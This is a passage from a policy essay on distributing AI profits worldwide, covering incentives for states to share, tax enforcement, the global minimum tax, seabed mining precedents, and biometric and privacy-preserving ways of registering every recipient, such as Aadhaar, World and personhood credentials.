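One common argument for joining early is that, while nobody knows which country will earn the largest AI profits, each might promise to share them as insurance against another country winning. Suppose the winner will earn $2 trillion a year and promises 20 per cent of it, or $400 billion, to everyone in the world equally. The United States would pay $400 billion if it won, but its residents, who are 4 per cent of the world's population, would receive about $16 billion if it lost. China's residents would receive about $70 billion if China lost. An equal global dividend is therefore very poor insurance for a rich country with a modest population. A direct deal between the two leading rivals would protect each of them far better, but it would exclude everyone else.

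Safety may give leading states a better reason to share. Dennis and colleagues suggest that these states could make a share of AI's benefits conditional on joining safety agreements. Their model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons. A government that feared dangerous AI might pay other countries a lot not to build it. Sharing the proceeds could also make losing a race to build more powerful systems less harmful, so that countries felt less need to cut corners. For this purpose, sharing money seems safer than sharing models or chips, which could lead a country that had been too far behind to compete to decide that it now had a chance.

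Leading states also want allies, suppliers and customers. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States pledged $100 million in 2024 to build skills and widen access to AI in developing countries, and that China lists "shared benefits" among the principles of its AI governance initiative. But these motives favour aid to chosen partners over a global dividend, which pays the residents of friendly and hostile countries alike.

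Stable demand is an even weaker reason to join. Companies that automate production need customers with money, and a dividend would give people money to spend. But if a country sends $100 abroad and foreigners spend $30 of it on that country's exports, its companies make $10 in profit at a margin of one third. Any single exporter would do better if other countries paid for the dividend.

All of these reasons can weaken over time. Insurance is worthless to a country that has already won. A country far ahead in AI may also have less need of foreign suppliers and less fear of tariffs, so P can fall just as the payments grow. Recipients would have few ways to force it to pay. Dennis and colleagues warn that if a leading state withdrew benefits that other countries had planned around, those countries could end up more vulnerable than if it had promised nothing.

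Handing over shares early reduces this danger, because the leading state then has to take something back instead of just failing to pay. But a fund's shares in an American company exist under American law, and Congress could change that law or tax away the dividends. A treaty also does not bind a country that never ratifies it. Nordhaus recalls that the United States was deeply involved in designing the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and then did not ratify it.

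### What the body would need to know about those who pay

The amount of monitoring needed depends on where the money comes from. A fund that owns shares in a company needs little beyond that company's share register and accounts. To collect a tax on personal wealth, tax authorities need to know what people own, including what they own through trusts and companies in other countries. Land registries and company registers hold some of this information, but countries differ in what they record and who may look at it. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' real owners, on the grounds that it interfered too much with private life.

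Governments have had more success with bank accounts. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which began operating in 2017, a bank determines where each foreign customer is resident for tax. Once a year, even if nobody suspects the customer of wrongdoing, it reports the customer's balance and investment income to its own tax authority, which sends the data to the authority in the customer's home country. More than 100 jurisdictions take part.

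The effect on tax evasion appears to be large. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimated that in 2013 households held financial wealth worth about 10 per cent of world GDP in tax havens, most of it hidden from their tax authorities. A decade later the proportion was about the same, but the central estimate was that only about a quarter of this wealth escaped tax. Estimates of hidden wealth are uncertain. Britain's latest official figure for tax lost through undisclosed foreign income is only £300 million and covers 2018–19. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Lawmakers Press Tax Authority for Update on Offshore Tax Gap* (2026) reports that members of Parliament have asked when a better figure will appear.

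The United States collects data on Americans' foreign accounts under its own law but has not joined the common standard. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) found that the standard reduced foreigners' deposits in offshore centres by more than a tenth, but that some of the money seemed to move to the United States. Bank data also do not cover houses, art or gold, so a permanent wealth tax would give people a reason to move their wealth into these assets.

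Auditing company profits takes more work. According to the National Audit Office's *Taxing large businesses* (2026), HMRC, the British tax authority, is investigating around half of all large business groups at any one time. An average group contains about 50 companies, and in October 2025 HMRC had £70.1 billion of large businesses' tax under consideration. *HMRC should consider making better use of its powers, say MPs* (2026), an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that HMRC's large business directorate brought in £95 for every £1 it spent on staff in 2024–25. But an investigation takes 16 months on average, and 97 months if it goes to court. HMRC has had a special sanctions regime for the worst offenders for ten years and has never put a large business into it.

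Auditing for the Windfall Clause would be more manageable because it would cover only a handful of companies. The sums in dispute would be far larger, though, and a company that contested its bill for eight years could keep hundreds of billions of dollars from people who needed the money in the meantime. A global body would also lack HMRC's power to demand documents and seize assets unless national governments lent it that power.

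To enforce a tax on computing power, inspectors would have to count chips. They could compare chipmakers' sales records with what they found in data centres, and use electricity bills to spot undeclared sites. A tax on each use of an AI model would require much more intrusive records than a yearly chip count, because inspectors would have to know how heavily each customer used the system. A sudden rise in use could reveal a company's research plans or a military operation. Even with a yearly count, governments would probably exempt military data centres, which would give companies a reason to put civilian work in them.

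People with access to such data can misuse it. Charles Littlejohn, an American tax contractor, leaked the tax returns of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people to journalists, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to five years in prison. Some readers will think that leak served the public, but someone else could use stolen data for blackmail. An autocratic government could use bank data to find the savings of opponents who had fled abroad. The head of a distributing body with files on every rich person and every large AI company could choose whom to audit and treat useful people and companies leniently.

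The body could avoid holding most of these files if national tax authorities kept the names and sent it only totals, which outside auditors would check against a sample of records. This would reduce the body's power, but it would also mean trusting governments that would gain by under-reporting. Surveillance of recipients is a separate problem that would involve far more people.

### The global minimum tax

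In 2021 more than 140 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits wherever they earn them. The rule applies to groups with yearly revenue above €750 million, according to *Multinational top-up tax* (2022), a British government notice. It makes staying out expensive for countries without using tariffs.

Suppose a group earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. It pays $50 million there and, leaving aside some deductions, owes another $100 million to reach the minimum. The low-tax country has the first right to collect that $100 million, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the group's home country can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under a backstop called the undertaxed profits rule. The low-tax country therefore has a reason to collect the $100 million itself,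 since the group will owe it either way.

This reasoning seems to have persuaded most of the places it was aimed at. Most former tax havens have adopted the tax, according to *With Trump, what is left of the global minimum tax?* (2026) by Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect large windfalls from it, despite earlier fears that companies would leave (Speck, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, 2026). Ireland's deputy prime minister, Simon Harris, expects €5 billion from the top-up tax next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

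In the United States, President Biden had sponsored the deal but could not get it through Congress, and President Trump withdrew from it on his first day back in office. Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* describes what followed. American officials objected above all to the backstop, which could allow other countries to tax profits that American companies earned in the United States. In May 2025 Congress proposed section 899, which would have put extra taxes on certain payments to people and companies from countries with "unfair foreign taxes". In June the other G7 countries agreed in principle to exempt American groups, and Congress dropped the proposal.

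Under the formal arrangement reached in January 2026, groups with an American parent company no longer owe top-up tax under the home-country rule or the backstop, provided that other countries write the exemption into their laws. They still owe domestic top-up taxes on profits earned in countries that have them, and Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, notes that they must still file the information returns. The US Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan* calls the deal a historic victory for American sovereignty.

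Other countries will bear part of the cost of the US exemption. Morning Star's *Britain losing £600m a year from US exemption* reports HMRC's estimate that it will cut Britain's yearly receipts from the minimum tax by more than a quarter, to £1.6 billion. A draft European Parliament committee report found that European companies operating in the United States would be at a disadvantage, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Minimum Tax Rules Hobble Europeans, EU Parliament Report Warns* (2026). Price (2026) writes in *The Pillar Two "Side-by-Side" Safe Harbour* that foreign groups now have one more reason to move their headquarters to the United States, though he expects only a minority to consider it.

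The European Commission is more positive. Its tax commissioner, Hoekstra (2026), told the Parliament that America's own rules also secure a minimum level of taxation and that American companies remain subject to the domestic top-up taxes of EU countries. Bruegel puts the American minimum at 14 per cent, applied to a much narrower base, and concludes that the exemption has not ended the global tax. It is more concerned about new allowances for tax incentives, which could let companies' real rates fall below 15 per cent. Governments plan to review the whole arrangement by 2029.

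For a distributing body, the top-up rule is the most promising device that governments have tried. It works without a world tax authority, and it got reluctant countries to join by offering them money that would otherwise go to someone else. But governments keep what they collect under the rule. Ireland's €5 billion goes to the Irish treasury, and Ireland would be less enthusiastic if it had to send the money to a global fund. A compromise might let the collecting country keep a share, for example 30 per cent. The low-tax country in the example above would then get $30 million by joining and nothing by staying out, provided that other countries would collect the tax in its place.

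The United States has stopped other countries from taxing the profits that its companies book at home, such as those a leading AI company books in California. Profits that these companies earn in Ireland or Britain can still be taxed. The dispute also tested Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders would not retaliate. The United States threatened to retaliate over a fairly modest tax, and the other countries gave in before the threat became law.

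### The deep seabed

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea already requires countries to share the wealth from a resource that nobody owns, the seabed beyond national waters. It made this seabed "the common heritage of mankind" and set up the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to license mining there and share the financial benefits fairly, with special regard to developing countries. The metals lie mostly in potato-sized nodules on the Pacific floor, and only a few rich countries had the technology to collect them.

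The original sharing rules were demanding. A company that wanted a mining site had to identify an area large enough for two sites, and the ISA would reserve one of them for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Governments had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine. Private miners had to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair terms if it could not buy that technology elsewhere. The rules also limited seabed output to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

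The United States refused to sign the convention, and most other industrial countries stayed out. In 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that removed the output limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the duty to finance the Enterprise. It kept the reserved areas and the principle of sharing, and offered the United States a guaranteed seat on the ISA's council. Developing countries had given up much of what they had won. Most industrial countries then joined. The United States, whose membership developing countries wanted most, signed the 1994 agreement but stayed outside because the Senate never approved it or the convention.

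The convention has 172 parties today, including the EU, according to Alberts and Alegría in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. The ISA has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001. It has received no applications for commercial mining, which has not begun anywhere in the world, so there has been no mining revenue to share.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. The order relies on a 1980 American law that Congress meant as a stopgap until the treaty was ready. The government holds that deep seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or navigation, which countries may exercise with reasonable regard for others. The ISA and the European Commission dispute this. In January 2026 the responsible agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issued a rule that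 lets a company apply for exploration and commercial mining at the same time, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

The first company to use the new procedure, Canada's The Metals Company, applied the next day. Its subsidiaries in Tonga and Nauru (Naoero) hold exploration contracts from the ISA. The company set up an American subsidiary and asked NOAA for permission to mine 65,000 square kilometres, partly in the areas those contracts cover. By Alberts and Alegría's count, at least seven companies have applied to the United States since April 2025. In the main mining region, the areas that companies have requested or received from the United States are about half as large as those under ISA contracts, and some overlap with areas the ISA has reserved for developing countries.

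NOAA has not yet issued a commercial permit. The Metals Company expects a decision by mid-December, according to *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026), but the company has also said the process should finish by early 2027. A senior NOAA official gave a slower timetable, promising the first permit within 12 months, according to Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*. Conservation groups are suing NOAA over its handling of one of the company's applications.

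The convention's members could penalise companies that mine outside the treaty by refusing to import their metals, because the treaty forbids members to recognise mining rights acquired that way. The Legal 500 warns that companies mining under American permits could face legal action in other countries. That may deter some investors, but it matters less to a company that can sell to American buyers.

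An AI company could move its claim to a country outside the system, as The Metals Company did. Sharing AI profits would also be harder than sharing seabed profits, because AI companies already own their models and data centres and have shareholders who would oppose giving up part of the profits. When governments agreed that nobody owned the seabed nodules, no one was yet making money from them.

### What governments want, and what the public would accept

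American officials have used similar arguments about tax, the seabed and AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. That objection would apply to a distributing body with power to tax American AI companies, but it might not apply to a voluntary programme that helped other countries buy American AI.

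China presents itself as the more cooperative of the two powers. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China has also accepted the revised minimum tax. But any Chinese government would find it much harder to give other countries a fixed share of Chinese companies' profits than to help them build and use AI.

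Developing countries have put much of their effort into the right to tax. African governments led the campaign for a UN tax convention because they think rich countries dominate talks at the OECD, where governments negotiated the minimum tax. In December 2024 the General Assembly approved the terms for negotiating the convention by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions. The United States, Britain and Japan voted against, and American negotiators walked out when the talks opened in February 2025. Negotiators aim to finish in 2027.

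One of the convention's first protocols will cover taxes on services sold across borders. If it gave a country more power to tax a foreign AI company's local sales, the country could recover some of the revenue it lost as AI replaced its workers, without waiting for a global fund to pay out. Countries with the fewest paying customers would recover the least. *EU losing 5 times Greenland’s GDP to Trump’s tax conquest*, from the campaign group Tax Justice Network, estimates that American multinationals cost the world's governments $495 billion in corporate tax between 2016 and 2021. The United States itself lost more than half of that, which gives American voters some reason to support stricter rules.

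Voters in rich countries may be more willing to share than their governments are. *Majority Support for Global Redistributive and Climate Policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) reports on a survey of 40,680 people in 20 high- and middle-income countries, which found widespread support for a global tax on the very rich that would help pay for development in low-income countries. Support was widespread even in rich countries whose residents would pay most of the tax.

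The three economists also questioned 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain about a specific plan. Countries would cap the world's carbon emissions, sell permits to emit, and use the revenue to pay every adult in the world about $30 a month. The economists told respondents the plan's net cost to a typical person in their own country, which was $85 a month in the United States and €25 in Germany. Even so, 76 per cent of the Europeans and 54 per cent of the Americans supported it.

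Those percentages may overstate support for a real proposal, because nobody was campaigning against the plan and the respondents did not have to pay. The economists checked for some of this. A method that let people express support without revealing their individual answer gave similar results, and in another experiment a left-wing candidate who endorsed the plan did not lose a significant share of votes. Support for a dividend from AI profits could be lower, because the plan in the survey would limit climate change as well as redistribute money. It could be higher, because most of the cost would fall on companies and their shareholders instead of on everyone who buys fuel.

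## Identifying every recipient without building a surveillance system

A body that pays governments, as the Global Justice Fund would, only needs to know each country's population. A body that pays people directly needs a register, because it must pay every living person once and stop when that person dies. An unchecked online form would not be enough, since software could fill it in for billions of people who do not exist.

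Mistakes in the register would usually cost the body less than the people affected. The dividend of $145 a person would total $1.2 trillion a year. If one person in a hundred claimed twice, the body would lose $12 billion, or 1 per cent of its budget. About 60 million people die each year, and if every death were reported a year late, payments to the dead would come to roughly $9 billion. Someone wrongly left out of the register would lose the whole payment, and may have no other income if paid work has become scarce. That is a good reason to accept some fraud rather than turn real people away.

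The body could not rely on existing records alone. The World Health Organization has estimated that four in ten deaths go unregistered, and the World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Many people would therefore have to enrol from scratch. Programmes that enrol people without existing records often use biometrics, which are physical measurements such as fingerprints or iris patterns, because people cannot forget them or leave them at home.

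### From enrolment to removal

The closest thing to a world register is Aadhaar, India's identity system, which has given more than a billion residents a twelve-digit number. To enrol someone, an operator records the person's name, date of birth, sex and address, takes a photograph, and scans ten fingerprints and both irises. UIDAI (2012), the authority that runs Aadhaar, reported that 0.14 per cent of people had no usable fingerprints or irises and that staff processed these cases by hand. At the same rate, a world register would have about 11 million such cases.

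Young children are a larger gap. *Measurement of Very Large Scale Biometric Systems*, a set of slides by Aadhaar's head of technology, Nadhamuni, gives five as the age when good biometrics can first be obtained. More than 600 million children are under five. An adult would have to collect their money, so the register would also need to record who is responsible for each child.

Next, a computer checks for duplicates by comparing the newcomer's biometrics with every stored record. Aadhaar makes more than 700 trillion comparisons a day and has rejected more than 90 million enrolment files for failing its quality and duplicate checks, according to Biometric Update's *Indian government conducts ongoing analysis of biometric identity database*. The body would have to keep everyone's biometrics so it could check people who enrolled later. Whoever controlled that database could also use it to identify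 someone from a fingerprint on a protest leaflet.

Authentication at each payment is simpler because it compares the person's finger or eye only with their own record. But every check can leave a log entry with the time, the place and the shop or bank involved. Monthly payments to eight billion people would produce nearly 100 billion entries a year. Officials could use them to work out who had moved house, who had left the country and which people regularly collected money at the same time.

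To remove dead recipients from its register, the institution could link the register to national death records where these exist. Elsewhere it could treat a successful fingerprint check as proof of life and stop paying anyone who missed or failed several checks in a row. This would also cut off hospital patients, prisoners and people whose fingerprints had worn away. The institution would have to record whom it removed and why, or people removed by mistake could not appeal.

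### Error rates at world scale

If authentication wrongly rejects 1 per cent of genuine recipients, it shuts out 80 million of 8 billion people at a single payment. If these errors were random, a second attempt would succeed for all but 800,000. In practice, the errors tend to affect the same people, because age and manual work wear down fingerprints, so some recipients might be rejected every month.

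Aadhaar's failure rate has been higher than 1 per cent. In a 2012 trial, its accuracy was 98 per cent for fingerprints and 99 per cent for irises. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018) reports that in everyday use, between 90.9 and 95.0 per cent of biometric checks matched each year from 2013 to early 2018. The ministry points out that a mismatch can be correct, for instance when someone is impersonating a recipient. Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent* reports that the failure rate for government services alone had reached 12 per cent by 2018.

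Bar and Bench reported that UIDAI told India's Supreme Court that people who fail an identity check need not lose their benefits, because the law requires agencies to offer another way to prove identity. In 2025, members of Parliament were still warning that failed checks could exclude eligible people from welfare, according to Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny*.

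Duplicate checking gets harder as the register grows. Let p be the probability that the biometrics of two different people match in one comparison, and N the number of stored records. The probability that a newcomer matches at least one stranger is

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to N × p when N × p is small. With 8 billion records, keeping such false matches down to one newcomer in a thousand requires a p of about 1.25 × 10⁻¹³, or one error in eight trillion comparisons.

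UIDAI tested its system by comparing 4 million people with 84 million stored records, and got 2,309 false matches, or 0.057 per cent of the people tested. Mathews's *Biometric identification* uses this result to calculate that p, the chance of a false match in a single comparison, was about 6.9 × 10⁻¹² in the field, almost six times what the devices' specifications implied. The table applies that figure to a register of 8 billion people. It also includes three estimates for iris scans from WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, which reproduces a chapter of an older white paper from the iris-scanning project World.

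| System | p per comparison | Newcomers who falsely match | Duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar in the field | 6.9 × 10⁻¹² | 5.4% | 0.035% |
| Both irises, John Daugman's published results | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Both irises, NEC's algorithm | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0001% | 9% |
| Both irises, World's early cautious estimate | 10⁻¹² | 0.8% | 1% |

The iris figures assume that errors in a person's two eyes are independent, which may be optimistic, and that the system declares a match only when both eyes match. If one eye were enough, two in three newcomers would match a stranger at Daugman's error rate once five million people had enrolled. Requiring both eyes to match lets more people enroll twice, as the row for NEC shows, but for a dividend this usually does less harm than rejecting newcomers as duplicates.

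Even at Aadhaar's rate, reviewing the false matches would be manageable. Enrolling 8 billion people would produce about 220 million of them. If comparing the records took five minutes per match, 9,000 people could clear them in a year. Nadhamuni also states in the slides that a system can keep its error rates low as it grows, whereas Mathews holds p fixed.

The bigger risk is that officials treat a match as proof of fraud. Mathews estimated that 6 per cent of matches would be mistakes among the first 100 million Indians to enrol, but 61 per cent among the last 100 million of 1.2 billion. In a world register, most people flagged late in enrolment would probably be innocent.

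### What happened when India tied benefits to fingerprints

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, studied biometric "Smartcards" in Andhra Pradesh. The government used the cards to pay public works wages and pensions, and introduced them in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. Local bank staff checked each person's biometrics and paid out cash in the village.

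On the works programme, people spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment and got it six to ten days sooner. Household earnings from the programme rose by 24 per cent while government spending on it stayed the same, so less money went missing on the way. The three economists estimate that this leakage fell by 41 per cent. They found no loss of access, and 90 per cent of the workers who had used the new system preferred it. The reduction in leakage was worth $38.5 million a year, against a cost of $4 million.

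The same economists ran a second experiment in Jharkhand, where the state began to require a fingerprint check when households collected subsidised food. The state introduced the check in random order across 132 subdistricts with about 15 million beneficiaries. The check alone did not reduce leakage. It slightly raised the average household's cost of collecting food, and households that had not yet linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10 per cent less food because of the check.

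Jharkhand then used the electronic records to decide how much grain to send, reducing a shop's next delivery if the records showed it should still have grain. Some dealers no longer had that grain, and their customers went short. Corruption fell during the reforms, but *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) estimates that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. The state had also been cancelling the ration cards of supposed "ghosts". The Wire reported from the same research that close to 88 per cent of the cancelled cards belonged to real households.

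In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published in Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and others object that summaries of the study gave the impression that an experiment had shown fingerprint checks reduced leakage. They are right that the randomised part of the study did not show this. Leakage fell with the later change to grain deliveries, which had no randomised comparison group, so the evidence that this change reduced leakage is weaker.

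Jharkhand was much stricter than Andhra Pradesh with people who could not use the new system. In Andhra Pradesh, only about half of payments went through Smartcards after two years, and people without a card could still get their money. A distributing body should therefore keep a way to pay people manually, but agents can use it to steal. An opinion article, ThePrint's *Aadhaar authentication failure in Supreme Court is a fake issue*, describes bank agents who entered a recipient's number with someone else's fingerprint until the check had failed more than five times. The rules then allowed a manual payment, which the agents kept. To detect such theft, the body could phone or visit a random sample of people recorded as paid manually.

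### Choosing recipients from phone records in Togo

A universal payment doesn't require anyone to work out who is poor. But Yelizarova's dividend would start with the poorest communities, and a fund short of money might pick out the poorest people within them. Togo tried this during the COVID-19 pandemic with Novissi, an emergency programme that paid about $10 every two weeks by mobile money.

Togo had no register of household incomes. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, helped the government extend Novissi to 60,000 people in Togo's 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. They identified those cantons using wealth estimates from satellite images. They then surveyed a sample of phone users about their living standards, trained a machine-learning model to predict the answers from phone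 records, and applied the model to other subscribers.

The budget covered 29 per cent of people in those areas. The phone model missed 53 per cent of the poorest 29 per cent, while the other methods available to the government missed between 59 and 78 per cent. Paying people by prefecture, a larger administrative unit, would have missed 61 per cent. Phone records therefore improved targeting modestly, but using them required analysing how each subscriber used a phone. When the model or the phone data was about 18 months out of date, its accuracy in identifying the poor fell by 10 to 14 per cent. People without access to a mobile phone could not get Novissi.

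Paying everyone in a chosen area would need less personal data than selecting only poorer people, though some of the money would go to people who are better off. This seems the better choice for a body that plans to reach everyone eventually.

### Misuse of recipients' data

Refugees often cannot refuse registration, because they need the food that comes with it. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that the UN refugee agency had collected biometric and other data from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and that Bangladesh had passed data on at least 830,000 people to Myanmar, whose army had driven most of them out. Bangladesh wanted Myanmar to assess who could return. Refugees said staff had told them they needed to register to get aid and had not mentioned Myanmar. The agency replied that it had explained the purpose, asked for consent and told people they would get aid either way.

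In Yemen, a dispute over who would control recipients' data held up food for hungry people. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, found that people were diverting food in areas under the Houthi movement, and wanted to register recipients with fingerprints and iris scans. The Houthis objected to a foreign agency controlling such data and accused it of spying. Both sides had good reason to worry, the WFP about theft and a government at war about a foreign database of its population. In June 2019 the WFP partly suspended its aid in the capital, Sanaa, which affected about 850,000 people. Distributions resumed after the two sides reached an agreement in August.

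Data collected for humanitarian purposes can also be stolen. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross disclosed that hackers had accessed data on more than 515,000 people, many of them missing or separated from their families by war. A global dividend would hold data on about 16,000 times as many people, plus any records its tax collectors kept on those who pay.

### World

World, originally called Worldcoin, is a private attempt to register every human being. Sam Altman co-founded it to give everyone on Earth a free share of a new cryptocurrency, and it scanned people's irises so that nobody could claim twice (Fortune, 2021). When it launched in 2023, Altman and his co-founder Alex Blania described it as a possible path to a basic income funded by AI.

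To sign up, a person looks into the Orb, a metal sphere that photographs the face and both irises. Software turns the iris images into a code of ones and zeros and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If there is no match, the person gets a World ID on a phone. The company says the Orb encrypts the images, sends them to the phone and then deletes its own copy, according to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*.

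World says that no single organisation holds the iris codes. In the simplest version of the technique, a computer generates a random string and combines it with the iris code to make a second string. Two organisations keep one string each, and each string looks like noise on its own. The organisations can jointly calculate whether two codes match without either seeing a code, though they could rebuild every code if they pooled their strings. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) objects that data derived from the iris still exists somewhere and criminals could steal it. Splitting the codes makes theft harder, because a thief has to break into several organisations. But a government that could compel all of them could still find out whether a particular person's eye was enrolled. The EU's data protection supervisor noted in September 2026 that the technique cannot guarantee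 data protection by itself, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, counted 18,038,855 verified people at the end of May 2026, about 0.2 per cent of humanity, after nearly three years of public operation. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) put the figure at about 17.9 million in mid-April, so World was adding around a million people a year. About 130 million babies are born each year, and World accepts only adults.

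World is also winding down its use of free tokens to drive growth and selling identity checks to businesses instead, according to The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents*. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that the token has lost around 95 per cent of its peak value. One new product shows other people on a Zoom call that a participant is human, and World offers to put Orbs in employers' offices.

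Regulators in many countries have acted against it, often because it paid people for their scans:

- **Hong Kong:** in May 2024 the privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".
- **Kenya:** in May 2025 the High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected, because it had obtained consent by offering tokens. The data protection authority has since confirmed the deletion, according to Biometric Update's *World's iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*.
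- **The Philippines:** in October 2025 the privacy commission ordered it to stop, on the grounds that the tokens were "undue influence".
- **Colombia:** in the same month the authorities ordered it to close and to delete its data, according to Biometric Update's *World's success in LatAm is based on dubious grounds*.
- **Thailand:** the authorities ordered it in late 2025 to delete the data of 1.2 million people.
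- **Brazil:** the data protection authority banned payment for scans in 2025. In July 2026 prosecutors in São Paulo sued, alleging that World had scanned more than 400,000 people there for between $59 and $138 each, mostly in poor areas. They want a permanent ban on paid scans, deletion of the data and at least R$240 million in compensation, according to Biometric Update's *São Paulo challenges World ID's biometric data collection practices*.

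World's replies mostly concern privacy. Tiago Sada, its chief product officer, says people understand that they do not have to hand their photos to Altman or anyone at World, and points to the company's published code. Lucía Camacho of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American campaign group, says the company argues that its processing leaves no personal data for the law to protect. When parents in Chile asked it to delete their children's scans, it answered that it was not based there. Tools for Humanity had not commented on the São Paulo lawsuit when Biometric Update reported it.

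These replies do not address the objection to paying people for scans, which would also apply to a distributing body. If tokens worth $100 can make a poor person's consent invalid, a dividend that people live on surely does. The body would need a law in each country allowing it to require biometrics and limiting their use. India's Supreme Court accepted something like this in 2018, when it let the state require Aadhaar for welfare but stopped private companies from demanding it. People who refused a scan would also need another way to enrol.

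### Proving that someone is a person without naming them

Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, in *Personhood Credentials* (2024), propose a digital credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. An issuer gives each person at most one. The holder can use it with different services, and neither those services nor the issuer can trace that use, even if they share their records. The issuer could be a government or another trusted organisation, and it does not have to use biometrics.

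Such a credential can rely on a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Applied to a monthly dividend, it could work like this:

1. The recipient's phone creates a long secret number. The issuer checks that the person has not enrolled before, and adds a scrambled version of the number to a public list. Nobody can work back from the list to the secret.
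2. In December the phone proves to the distributing body that it holds the secret behind one of the entries, without showing which.
3. The phone also sends a code calculated from the secret and the words "December 2026". The same secret always gives the same code for that month, so the body can refuse a second claim.
4. In January the calculation gives a different code, and the body cannot tell that the two claims came from the same person.

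The body learns that an eligible person has claimed, but not who it was, while the issuer knows who enrolled, but not when or where they collect. This would remove most of the record that ordinary authentication creates of each person's payments. But the bank account or registered phone number that receives the money usually has a name attached, so full anonymity would require cash or some digital equivalent.

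The proof also doesn't show who controls the phone. A broker could buy thousands of credentials from people who need money quickly, much as brokers in Russia bought vouchers, and a violent husband could take his wife's. Requiring a fingerprint at each payment would make this harder but bring back authentication errors.

A simpler approach is to keep the biometrics on a card. The terminal compares the recipient's finger with a fingerprint stored on their own card, so no central copy is needed. The Red Cross adopted a policy along these lines for aid in 2019. A card hides the fingerprint from the paying organisation and from anyone who hacks its systems, and it can work without an internet connection. But without a central copy, the system cannot stop someone from enrolling in two places and getting two cards. If one person in a hundred did so, the cost would be the $12 billion calculated above.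 The body might reasonably decide to pay that rather than keep a database of everyone's iris scans.

All these designs leave the issuer able to refuse or revoke a credential. It has to be able to revoke some, because people die and thieves steal phones. To remove the dead, it must keep a record of which entry belongs to whom, and that record would also let it delete a journalist's entry. Some governments already use benefits to reward supporters and punish opponents. Credentials could instead expire every year unless the holder renewed them in person. The issuer could then no longer cut off a chosen person mid-year, but it could still refuse to renew. If 1 per cent of people failed to renew by mistake, 80 million would need help.

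Several issuers would weaken this power, since someone rejected by one could go to another. But if three issuers did not compare their records, anyone could claim three times, and if they did compare them, the result would be something like a single register. A possible compromise is to give each region one ordinary issuer and an independent one that enrols only people the first has refused. The Rohingya, most of whom Myanmar does not recognise as citizens, would need the independent issuer from the start, along with a rule that it could never pass their data to a government.

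## Delivering cash, goods or computing power, and attaching conditions

Once a distributing body knows whom to pay, it has to choose what to send them. A payment worth $145 a year could arrive as money, food and medicine, access to an AI system, or company shares. The body needs to know more about people the more it chooses on their behalf.

| What arrives | What the body must know | What the recipient can decide |
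|---|---|---|
| Cash | Who the person is and where to send the money | What to buy, and when |
| Goods and services | Who lacks which item, where and when | Whether to use the item or try to sell it |
| Access to AI | Who has a device, a connection and a language the system handles well | What to use the system for, within the supplier's rules |
| Computing power | Which organisations can make use of it | Which models to train or run |
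| Shares | Who owns each share and who inherits it | Whether to keep or sell it, if sales are allowed |

People can spend cash on whatever they lack, including AI, and Dennis and colleagues suggest recipients may value it more than goods of the same price. But few poor people would spend it on the best AI systems. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average yearly income in low-income countries.

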